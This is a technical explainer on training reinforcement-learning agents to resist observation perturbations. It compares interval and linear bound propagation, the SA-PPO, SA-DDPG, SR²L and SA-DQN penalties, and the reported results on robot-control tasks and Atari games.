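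Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds even for a small network such as f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0.5 and 1.5. The inputs to the two ReLU units lie in [1.5, 2.5] and [0.5, 1.5]. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is always (x + 1) − x = 1. IBP treats the two intervals as independent, so it computes a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and an upper bound of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. An output of 2 would require x to be 1.5 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second at the same time.

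Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping expressions in x instead of pairs of numbers. The backward method, used by the CROWN algorithm, starts at the output and replaces each neuron with an expression in the neurons before it until only the input remains. In the example, it starts from h₁ − h₂, the difference between the two ReLU outputs. Over this range, h₁ equals x + 1 and h₂ equals x, so substitution gives (x + 1) − x. The x cancels, so both bounds are exactly 1.

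If the input z of a ReLU unit can be negative or positive, with limits l < 0 < u, no single line matches the function. The method then uses two:

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

To get an upper bound on the output, the method substitutes the upper line for each unit with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each unit with a negative one. It does the reverse for a lower bound. This gives an expression w · x + b, whose largest value over all x within ε of s in each coordinate is w · s + b + ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

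If the input range is instead [−0.5, 0.5], the choice of α affects the upper bound. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.25, so the output is at least (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75, which is never below 0.5. The upper bound is (x + 1) − αx, whose maximum is 1 for α = 1 but 1.5 for α = 0.

| Input range | True output range | IBP | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | exactly 1 | 0 to 2 | exactly 1 |
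| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 with α = 1; 0.5 to 1.5 with α = 0 |

An optimizer can select better lines, but Xu and colleagues note that such refinements typically cost much more.

Another reason the backward method takes a lot of computation is that it needs the limits l and u of each hidden neuron's input to draw the lines for that neuron. Computing these limits with the same method requires a separate backward calculation for every hidden layer. A hybrid called IBP+Backward uses IBP for the hidden neurons and runs the backward calculation only for the output. In the first example above, IBP's limits for the hidden neurons are exact, so the hybrid also gives exactly 1.

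Zhang and colleagues used this hybrid in all their experiments. For PPO and DDPG, they also mixed its bounds with plain IBP bounds during training, on a schedule similar to one used in work on image classifiers. The mixture is still a valid upper bound because it is a weighted average of two valid upper bounds.

### Why loose bounds interfere with learning

Suppose the small network f gives the mean action of a policy with σ = 1. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the mean is constant, so the true KL divergence is 0. IBP allows the mean to lie as far as 1 from its actual value, which gives a KL bound of 0.5. Training can reduce this penalty only by changing the weights, even though the policy is already smooth in this range. In a deeper network, each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, and the error usually grows. The penalty may then push the weights towards zero and leave the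 policy unable to react to changes that matter.

In an image-classification experiment, training with tighter bounds improved both ordinary accuracy and guaranteed robustness. Xu and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation size of 8/255. The network misclassified 57.95% of unperturbed test images when trained with IBP and 53.71% when trained with the tighter hybrid bounds. The share of images for which the bounds could not rule out a successful attack also fell, from 69.56% to 66.62%.

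The gap can be much wider for networks trained without bounds. In the same paper, a Transformer classified the sentiment of sentences in which one word could be replaced by a synonym. IBP guaranteed a correct answer for 0.6% of the test sentences, while linear bounds guaranteed one for 65.0% with the same network. But linear bounds guaranteed no correct answers for an LSTM, another standard architecture.

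Zhang et al. and Xu et al. warn that loose IBP bounds make training unstable, but they rely on earlier work with classifiers. Neither group tested plain IBP as the training bound for a reinforcement learning agent.

### Raising ε gradually

Training begins with ε = 0 and gradually increases it to the target value, because a full-sized ball at the start would penalize the agent before it has learned a useful policy. Small balls also make the bounds tighter, since the intervals are narrower and fewer ReLU units can switch between zero and positive output. By the quadratic approximation above, halving ε reduces the worst KL divergence of a given policy to about a quarter, so the penalty is weak at first and grows with ε.

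Zhang and colleagues call their versions of the three algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. Each has its own schedule, which is the same whether they search for the worst perturbation or compute bounds.

| Algorithm | Steps without penalty | Steps with rising ε | Steps at full ε | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO (Hopper, Walker2d) | none | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 10 SGLD steps of ε/10 |
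| SA-DDPG | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 5 SGLD steps of ε/5 |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million | 4 million | 0.5 million | PGD |

SA-PPO and SA-DDPG spend only the last quarter of training at the full perturbation size, and SA-DQN only the last twelfth.

### What the two approaches cost

On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues took about 15 hours to train a plain DQN agent for 6 million frames on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Gradient search raised this to about 40 hours, and the convex relaxation raised it to about 50, only a quarter longer than the search.

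In simulated robot tasks, ten search steps slow training by less than a factor of ten because the networks are small and the physics simulation takes most of the time. Li and colleagues ran ten SGLD steps per state on an ordinary processor and report training times of roughly 2 hours for Hopper and 9 for Ant, about twice those of plain PPO.

Zhang and colleagues computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA, software developed by Xu and colleagues. Previously, researchers had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each type of network. auto_LiRPA derives them automatically from a model written in PyTorch, a common programming library, much as PyTorch derives gradients. The bounds are differentiable, so a training algorithm can minimize them like any other loss.

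Xu and colleagues also introduced loss fusion, which helps when a network has many outputs. The hybrid method normally needs a separate backward calculation for each output, but loss fusion treats the final loss as the only output and bounds it directly. For the CIFAR-10 network, one pass through the training data took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with the hybrid and 33 with the hybrid plus loss fusion. On a dataset with 200 categories, the hybrid ran out of memory without loss fusion. Zhang and colleagues mention loss fusion as a way to speed up their Atari training.

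### Search or bounds?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, better guarantees during training did not consistently produce better agents. The attacked return below is the lowest return under five attacks for the PPO tasks, and the return under a ten-step PGD attack for the Atari games.

| Task | Search: clean return | Search: attacked return | Bounds: clean return | Bounds: attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
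| Hopper (PPO) | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner (DQN) | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

Search gave higher returns under attack in all three PPO tasks, while bounds gave higher returns in these three games. In Pong, both reached the maximum of 21. The DDPG results were mixed. One plausible reason for the pattern is that a short search can miss far more in an image, which has thousands of pixels, than in a robot's observation. The paper did not test this explanation, and each row of the table compares only one agent per method. Freeway also shows a possible drawback of bounds, since the agent lost nothing under attack but scored about 4 points less when it was not attacked.

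Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which trains on plain IBP bounds because they take little computation. They report 2 to 10 times less computation than the SA methods and better resistance to attacks, which is evidence that IBP can work in reinforcement learning despite the warnings. The same method could use tighter bounds, but would need more computation.

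BARPO, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, searches for the worst perturbation. In their experiments, which compared it with RADIAL and other methods, RADIAL had a clean return of 2,531 on Walker2d, compared with 4,662 for plain PPO and 4,732 for BARPO. On Hopper, RADIAL slightly exceeded plain PPO. Loose bounds may have contributed to RADIAL's lower return on Walker2d, but RADIAL also uses a different training loss, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bounds.

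## How do SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalize changes in continuous actions?

Joint torques vary continuously, so a penalty for a robot controller has to measure how far an observation error moves the action. SA-PPO measures this shift relative to the random noise in the policy's actions. SA-DDPG trains a deterministic policy and directly penalizes the distance between the actions it chooses with and without the error. Zhang and colleagues derived both penalties from their bound on lost return.

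### From KL divergence to a squared shift

A PPO agent draws its action from a Gaussian around the mean action μ(s). If the action has k coordinates and the Gaussians at s and ŝ have covariance matrices Σ(s) and Σ(ŝ), the KL divergence between them is

KL = ½ · [ log(|Σ(ŝ)| / |Σ(s)|) + tr(Σ(ŝ)⁻¹ Σ(s)) + (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(ŝ)⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) − k ]

where |Σ| is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Zhang and colleagues assume that the covariance is diagonal and the same in every state. The two determinants are then equal and the logarithm is 0. The trace equals k and cancels the −k at the end, which leaves

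KL = ½ · sum over i of [μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)]² / σᵢ²

with σᵢ the standard deviation of action coordinate i. Swapping s and ŝ no longer changes the result.

Suppose an observation error moves the mean torques of Hopper's three joints by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and their standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.25, and the divergence is half their sum, 0.165. The joint with the smallest shift contributes the most because its actions are the least noisy.

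### One training iteration of SA-PPO

SA-PPO adds the largest such divergence in each ball to the ordinary PPO loss. Training minimizes

− average of min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) + κ · average of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

Here r is the new probability of the action taken divided by the old one, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. The pseudocode by Zhang and colleagues lacks the minus sign at the front, so taken literally it would train the agent to earn as little as possible. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, rewrote the algorithm from scratch and print it with the correct sign. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used for Hopper, one iteration of that version runs as follows:

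1. The agent acts on true observations for 2,048 steps, drawing its actions from the current policy.
2. The algorithm adds up the discounted reward that followed each step and estimates the advantages, using a value network that predicts returns.
3. It sets the current ε. At iteration 366 of 976, halfway through the gradual increase, ε is 0.0375.
4. It draws 64 of the stored states, searches each ball for the worst observation or bounds the change there, and adds κ times the result to the clipped loss.
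5. It updates the policy network and returns to step 4 with another 64 states. Ten passes through the data give 320 updates.

The value network gets its usual updates, without the penalty. In the pseudocode for Zhang and colleagues' search version, the search for the worst observations runs once per iteration, before any update. Andam and colleagues repeat the search for every minibatch, which keeps the perturbations current as the policy changes.

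SA-PPO clips only the return part of the loss, so the penalty still applies in full when the ratio r is outside the clipping range.

The stored states come from the old policy, but the penalty should protect the new one. In a separate paper unifying the regularization methods, Andam and colleagues prove that the bound on lost return still holds for these states with an added term proportional to the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. SA-PPO does not explicitly minimize this term, but PPO's limit on the size of each update tends to keep it small.

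Instead of choosing κ by trial and error, the same paper sets a minimum for the return under the worst adversary and adjusts the weight during training. The weight rises while the estimated worst-case return is below the minimum and falls once the policy meets it. Ordinary SA-PPO can be viewed as solving the same constrained problem with a fixed weight.

### Can a noisier policy lower the penalty?

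Doubling every σ reduces the SA-PPO penalty to a quarter, even if the mean action remains just as sensitive to the observation. If the agent samples its actions, the policy does become smoother, because the action distributions for the original and perturbed observations overlap more and an attack changes the probabilities less. The extra noise may lower the return, so the PPO part of the loss counteracts it.

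Many agents stop sampling their actions after training. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses random actions in training but the mean action at test time. An attack on such an agent changes its action only by shifting the mean. In a one-dimensional action, a divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a shift of 0.02 when σ is 0.1 and of 0.2 when σ is 1. An attack can therefore shift one agent's action ten times as far as another's even when both have the same penalty.

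Whether training can lower the penalty by increasing σ depends on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a function of the mean's parameters only, so only the PPO loss would update σ. Andam and colleagues apply the combined loss to all policy parameters, including the covariance. Treating σ as a constant in the penalty, or fixing it throughout training, would remove the incentive to increase it.

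Even then, σ affects how strongly the penalty acts on the mean, because the coefficient of the squared shift is κ/(2σ²). PPO often reduces σ as the agent improves. If σ falls from 1 to 0.3 and κ stays the same, the coefficient grows elevenfold. Differences in σ also complicate comparisons of κ between tasks. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists settings for a method that combines the SA-PPO penalty with a trained attacker. The settings are κ = 0.3 and initial σ = 1.0 for Hopper, and κ = 0.03 and initial σ = 0.5 for HalfCheetah. The coefficient therefore starts at 0.15 for Hopper and 0.06 for HalfCheetah, which differ by a factor of 2.5, while the κ values differ by a factor of 10.

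### SA-DDPG and imagined noise

DDPG's action π(s) is deterministic, so any change in it, small or large, gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the agent as if it added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every action coordinate.

The action distributions at s and ŝ are then two Gaussians of equal width whose centres lie a distance d = ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ apart. Their probabilities differ most for the event that the action falls on one particular side of the plane halfway between the centres. This event has probability Φ(d/2σ) under one distribution and 1 − Φ(d/2σ) under the other, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small d,

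total variation distance = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≈ d/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40 · d/σ

Zhang and colleagues give √(2/π) · d/σ, or about 0.80 · d/σ, which is twice as much. Their proof integrates the absolute difference between the two densities without halving it, so their measure ranges from 0 to 2. Elsewhere in the paper, including the proof of the bound on lost return, they use the halved definition. With d = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the exact distance is 0.197, but their formula gives 0.399, which is above the upper limit of 0.25 that follows from the KL divergence. The error is harmless in training because κ can absorb any constant factor.

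The resulting penalty is the sum over sampled states of

max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖

Their pseudocode leaves out the factor in front, and σ along with it. SA-DDPG therefore cannot reduce its penalty by imagining more noise.

At every environment step, SA-DDPG stores the latest transition and draws a batch of older ones. It updates the critic as DDPG does, then finds or bounds the worst change in the actor's output for each state in the batch, and updates the actor. The actor update should raise the critic's estimate minus κ times the penalty, though the printed formula has a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

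SA-DDPG's penalty weights are far larger than SA-PPO's. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 30 to 1,000 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and from 0.1 to 3 on two tasks with fewer dimensions. One likely reason SA-DDPG needs larger weights than SA-PPO is that DDPG's actor maximizes the critic's estimate of the full return, with no rescaling of the rewards, so the penalty is weighed against much larger numbers.

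The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a finished agent that acts on π(s) alone, without the imagined noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent could add the noise at test time. But if actions range from −1 to 1 and no perturbation moves them by more than 0.01, σ would have to be above 0.4 for the bound to be informative at γ = 0.99. Few controllers would work well with that much noise, and the guarantee would only compare the noisy agent under attack with the same noisy agent without an attack.

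The practical case for SA-DDPG is that a small change in torque usually causes a small change in motion. Turning this into a guarantee would require knowing how the reward and the next state depend on the action, which Zhang and colleagues consider too hard for most simulated robots.

### SR²L: the same idea for faster learning

Shen, Li and colleagues independently developed nearly the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020). Their method, SR²L, was mainly meant to help agents learn from less experience. In a physical system, similar states usually lead to similar next states, so the researchers expect a good policy to be smooth as well. Penalizing abrupt changes in action narrows the range of policies that training has to search.

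SR²L has a version for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits each update by an explicit bound on KL divergence. This version's penalty uses the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For Gaussians with a shared covariance, both directions are equal, so the penalty is the same as SA-PPO's up to a constant factor.

For the DDPG actor, SR²L penalizes the squared change in the action, whereas SA-DDPG penalizes the unsquared change. In SA-DDPG, reducing a change from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty by as much as reducing one from 0.50 to 0.49. With the square, the second reduction lowers the penalty 33 times as much as the first. The SR²L penalty therefore acts mainly on states where the action changes a lot and has little effect on small changes. The squared penalty also resembles the one in SA-PPO with a fixed σ.

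Another variant leaves the actor alone and smooths the critic. To the critic's usual loss it adds

λ · max over ŝ in B(s) of [Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a)]²

where λ is the penalty weight and a is the stored action. A smooth critic doesn't guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose that steering left has a Q-value of 10.0 and steering right 9.9, and that the two values swap at a neighbouring observation. Each Q-value has changed by only 0.1, but the best action has flipped.

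However, the flip loses little value. If no Q-value changes by more than η inside the ball, the best action at ŝ is worth at most 2η less at s than the best action at s. Smoothing the critic therefore does more to limit the lost value than to limit the change in action. This holds only to the extent that the critic is accurate and smooth for all relevant actions, and the penalty covers only actions in the stored data. Where the true value drops sharply, as at the edge of a cliff, a smooth critic would be wrong.

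Shen and colleagues trained ten policies for each algorithm and task, with 500,000 environment steps each. On four simulated robots, TRPO with the penalty reached a higher average return than plain TRPO and varied less between runs. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the worst runs improved most, while the best runs stayed about the same. Both DDPG variants also did better than plain DDPG. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because a grid search selected the perturbation size and penalty weight, while all other settings stayed at the software's defaults.

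The SR²L experiments also perturbed the observations of trained agents on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. Return fell more slowly with SR²L under both random noise and an attack. But the attack searched for the largest change in the action, which SR²L training had already reduced. An attack aimed at low return would have been a harder test.

### Results of the original SA experiments

Zhang and colleagues scored each agent by its average return over 50 episodes under the most damaging of five attacks. Compared with plain PPO, the search version of SA-PPO nearly doubled this return on Hopper and raised it from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 observation coordinates. Under attack, the plain PPO agents kept 17% to 23% of their clean return, while the SA-PPO agents kept 40% on Hopper, 50% on Walker2d and 92% on Humanoid.

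PPO results can vary widely between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents per setting with both plain PPO and SA-PPO and attacked all of them. The median and both quartiles of return under attack were higher with SA-PPO, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

The tuning somewhat favored plain PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO used the general training settings that an earlier search had found best for plain PPO, apart from κ. On Humanoid, those settings gave plain PPO a return of only about 2,000, so the researchers retuned it and reached about 5,000. SA-PPO earned similarly high returns with either set.

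The average makes the improvement on Walker2d look more reliable than it is. The attacked return had a standard deviation of 1,205 across episodes, so the agent still did badly in many of them. When Andam and colleagues trained their own version and tested it with a far larger collection of attacks, the lowest return on Walker2d was 401.

The SA-DDPG experiment covered five tasks, with 11 training runs per setting. For each setting, the table shows results for the agent with the median attacked return. Clean return is before the slash and attacked return is after it.

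| Task | ε | Plain DDPG | SA-DDPG, search | SA-DDPG, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

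Both versions beat plain DDPG under attack on every task. On InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the version with bounds lost no return under attack. Return without attacks rose on Ant and Walker2d but fell slightly on Hopper and Reacher. Training on attacked observations again did worse. When half of the training steps were attacked, DDPG's return under attack on Hopper dropped from 606 to 41.

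Search gave higher returns under attack on Ant, Hopper and Reacher, while bounds gave higher returns on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. Including the three PPO tasks, search did better in six of eight comparisons, though the difference on Reacher is negligible. This is surprising because Andam and colleagues found a bug in the original search code that made the added noise very small early in training, when the search needs that noise to leave the true state. The bug makes it unlikely that search did better by finding the worst observations more reliably. A weaker penalty may have left the policy more freedom to learn, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

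### Later uses

Later work often combines the penalty with other training terms. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses attacked observations in the PPO loss and varies the weight of the SA-PPO term during training. It also adds a term that penalizes local changes in the policy that are not worst cases, which requires one extra network evaluation per minibatch.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) applies a similar penalty to small drones that must stay apart while someone may be falsifying their GPS positions. It penalizes the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions on true and falsified observations. A second KL term keeps the policy close to a previously trained one when observations are correct. This discourages the policy from ignoring its observations, since doing so would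 make it differ from the earlier policy almost everywhere.

Wu and colleagues used SR²L with PPO to control three flying agents that collect data from sensors on the ground. They trained a second network to output the worst perturbation instead of searching for it separately in each state. They tested five models 100 times each and measured how long the task took.

| Perturbation | Size ε | Time without SR²L | Time with SR²L |
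|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.08 | 18.15 |
| Random | 0.05 | 18.68 | 18.33 |
| From the trained network | 0.025 | 19.33 | 18.51 |
| From the trained network | 0.05 | 19.76 | 18.84 |

Under the strongest perturbation, the smoothed policy was about 5% faster than the plain policy, and its standard deviation was 1.12 compared with the plain policy's 2.85. The plain policy lost less than 10% of its speed, so this task left little room for improvement.

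Their policy also differs from SA-PPO's in that σ depends on the state, so the simplified formula for the KL divergence no longer applies. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the mean stays the same, the divergence is 0.81. Shifting the mean by 0.1 with σ constant at 0.2 gives only 0.125. If KL divergence were used to measure change, the second network could concentrate on perturbations that alter the noise. Changes in the noise would not affect these agents at test time, because they then act on the mean.

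## How does SA-DQN keep the preferred action from changing?

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the total variation distance between its policy at s and at ŝ is 0 if that action is the same at both observations and 1 otherwise.

Training cannot reduce this distance directly because a slight change to the network's weights usually leaves the distance at exactly 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty based on how close another action's Q-value comes to overtaking that of the preferred action.

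### The hinge penalty

Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s. The SA-DQN penalty for that state is

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c )

The expression in square brackets is a rival action's lead over a\*, and it is negative as long as a\* stays ahead. The margin c is a small positive constant. Once a\* leads by at least c at every observation in the ball, the penalty reaches its minimum of −c and no longer affects the weights.

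Suppose the agent can move up or down, with Q-values of 3.0 and 2.6 at the true state, and c is 0.1. The table shows four possible outcomes at the worst observation in the ball.

| Effect on the gap | Q(ŝ, up) | Q(ŝ, down) | Lead of "down" | Penalty | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows to 0.30 | 2.90 | 2.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Narrows to 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
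| Closes | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on how the agent breaks ties |
| Reverses | 2.60 | 2.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

In the first case, training doesn't push the gap wider, even though it has shrunk from 0.4. In the second, "up" is still the preferred action, but by less than the margin c, so training pushes the gap wider. With c = 0, that push would stop as soon as "up" was ahead by any amount, and the next weight update could put another action ahead.

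The margin c also connects the penalty to the bound on lost return. Adding c to the penalty and dividing by c gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 in the four cases. This value is never less than the total variation distance, and its average over visited states is an upper bound on the share of those states where a perturbation can change the action.

SA-DQN does not penalize changes in the Q-values themselves. If the Q-values of the preferred action and its rival both fall by 1 at some observation, their ranking and the penalty stay the same, whereas SA-PPO penalizes every shift in the mean action. However, SA-DQN's penalty does not account for how much worse the rival action would be in the true state, a limitation that later Q-value methods try to correct.

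### One training step

SA-DQN adds the penalty to DQN's usual objective, the temporal-difference (TD) loss, which measures how far a Q-value is from its target. A training step works as follows:

1. The agent acts on the true observation and stores the transition.
2. The algorithm draws 32 stored transitions, favouring those with large errors.
3. For each one it computes the target y, the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value of the next state. These next-state values come from a copy of the network that the algorithm usually refreshes only every 2,000 steps, which keeps the targets steady in between.
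4. It finds a\* for each state with the current network, then searches the ball for the worst observation or bounds the lead of each rival.
5. It updates the network to reduce the average of TD loss + κ · penalty. Zhang and colleagues chose κ from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

The stored action can differ from a\*, the action the current network prefers, because the agent may have acted at random to explore or followed an older version of the network. The TD loss corrects the Q-value of the stored action, while the penalty protects a\*.

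The relaxation version bounds the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) directly, because separate bounds on the two Q-values would not account for the fact that a perturbation often shifts both together. If the upper bound is negative for every a ≠ a\*, it also proves that no observation in the ball can change the action.

### The preferred action as a label

Zhang and colleagues compare the task to robust image classification, with a\* as the correct label, so many defences for classifiers also apply here. They note that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, could replace the hinge loss.

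Unlike a classification label, which is fixed and comes from outside the network, the label here is the action the network currently prefers, a\*. Suppose that early in training the Q-values are 0.30 for "up" and 0.25 for "down", but "down" is really the better action. The penalty then raises the value of "up" and lowers that of "down" for nearby observations, while the TD loss pushes them the opposite way. If the TD loss outweighs the penalty and the value of "down" becomes higher, a\* switches to "down" and the penalty starts to favor that action instead.

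Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, raise this objection against RADIAL, but it applies equally to SA-DQN. They also observe that SA-DQN's clean return on the game BankHeist tended to decline during training. They attribute this to the robustness objective diverging from the standard loss, which leads the agent to learn worse actions.

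Q-values also differ from a classifier's scores in that their size matters. A classifier only has to rank the correct label first, so training can push its scores arbitrarily far apart. Q-values predict return, and the true gap between two actions may be tiny. With γ = 0.99, delaying the best action by one step may lower the return by only 1% of the state's value, or 0.02 if the value is 2. If c is larger than that gap, accurate Q-values cannot meet the margin the penalty requires.

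A simplified calculation shows how large the distortion can become. Suppose the network can set each Q-value independently, the preferred action makes up 90% of the stored transitions from a state and its rival 10%, and κ is 0.01. For small errors, the gradient of the TD loss is proportional to the error, while the gradient of the penalty is constant. The two balance when the preferred Q-value is 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011 too high and the rival's is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 too low, unless the gap reaches the margin first. The inflated value then enters the targets of earlier states. If every step adds the same error and the discount factor is 0.99, the error in the preferred Q-value grows to 0.011/(1 − 0.99), or about 1.1. This is more than the agent can receive in one step, since Zhang and colleagues clip rewards to between −1 and 1.

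These problems make it important that SA-DQN trains without the penalty for its first 1.5 million steps. The gradual increase in ε that follows would not be enough on its own, because the SA-DQN penalty, unlike the SA-PPO penalty, does not vanish at ε = 0. It still applies to any margin below c at the true state, so using it from the first step would reinforce a nearly random ranking of the actions.

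After 1.5 million steps the ranking should be better, but it is still far from final. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames in total and say that most DQN papers use 20 million. Li and colleagues added the penalty only after the agent had completed 6 million ordinary steps. Their relaxation version of SA-DQN still scored only 30.0 on Freeway without an attack, compared with 33.9 for the plain agent, so premature labels are probably not the main reason for the lower score.

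### Results on four Atari games

Before SA-DQN, the main defence of this kind was RS-DQN (Robust Student-DQN), from 2019. It uses two networks: one learns Q-values in the usual way, and the other, the student, learns to imitate the first network's choices while also being trained to resist perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this allows the student to be constrained without strongly affecting how the Q-values are learned. The first network may still give the student wrong labels, but the robustness term does not distort the Q-values used to choose them. The method also requires the student to imitate the first network well.

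The table gives clean return before the slash and attacked return after it, with ε = 1/255. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except those for plain DQN on RoadRunner, which come from Oikarinen and colleagues. The attack on RS-DQN used only 4 gradient steps, while the others used 10.

| Game | Plain DQN | RS-DQN | SA-DQN, search | SA-DQN, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 19.7 / 18.1 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
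| Freeway | 34.0 / 0 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 239 / 191 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 12,107 / 5,753 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

The relaxation version lost almost none of its return under attack in any game, and attacks with 50 gradient steps did no more damage than attacks with 10. The search version kept 60% of its clean return on RoadRunner, 70% on Freeway and 81% on BankHeist. A plain DQN agent trained with half of its frames under attack did worse, with returns under attack of 0 on Freeway and 9 on BankHeist.

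The relaxation version's clean score on Freeway fell from 34 to 30, but the search version scored 33.9 with the same form of penalty, so the margin alone does not explain the drop. A more likely cause is that the upper bounds overstate other actions' lead over the preferred one and keep the penalty active in many more states. But on RoadRunner, the search version's clean return was about 10,000 points lower than the relaxation version's, so the difference could also be random variation in training.

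Under attack, RS-DQN did better than both versions of SA-DQN on Freeway and much worse on the other games, except Pong, where the gap was small. Zhang and colleagues attribute SA-DQN's advantage to training the agent directly instead of by imitation. The comparison cannot confirm this, because RS-DQN's clean return on BankHeist was less than a fifth of plain DQN's, which might reflect a different training setup as much as the method. Oikarinen and colleagues could not test RS-DQN further because neither its code nor its trained agents were public.

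### Re-tests and larger perturbations

Other groups have largely reproduced the results at ε = 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues measured SA-DQN's return under attack as 44,300 on RoadRunner and 1,237 on BankHeist. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), its return on BankHeist stayed between 1,233 and 1,237 in six tests with different attacks.

Li and colleagues also took agents trained for ε = 1/255 and attacked them with perturbations three and five times as large. The table shows the agents' returns under a ten-step gradient attack.

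| Game | Search, 1/255 | Search, 3/255 | Search, 5/255 | Relaxation, 1/255 | Relaxation, 3/255 | Relaxation, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 |
| Freeway | 23.4 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| BankHeist | 966 | 36 | 1 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 |
| RoadRunner | 20,482 | 0 | 0 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |

Neither version was trained for these larger balls, so failing on them does not contradict the original claim. The failures do show that the search version has little margin beyond the perturbation size it was trained on. On BankHeist it lost almost all of its return at 3/255, where the relaxation version still earned 98% of its clean return. On Pong, even the relaxation version fell from a perfect score at 3/255 to near-total defeat at 5/255.

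Surviving this attack at 1/255 may also be easier than it seems. Oikarinen and colleagues found that A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together, kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points on RoadRunner without any robust training. That is more than the search version of SA-DQN scored under attack. They suggest this is because the network's pooling layers dampen small changes to the image and A3C's more random training accustoms the agent to occasional wrong actions.

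They therefore added a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the test uses interval bounds to list every action that a perturbation might trigger, then makes the agent take the listed action it rates lowest. A3C and SA-DQN both scored 0 on RoadRunner in this test, although SA-DQN had scored 44,300 under the gradient attack. Since the bounds can include actions that no real perturbation would trigger, a score of 0 does not prove that a successful attack exists. SA-DQN did well on the other three games, with 1,197 on BankHeist and no loss on Pong or Freeway.

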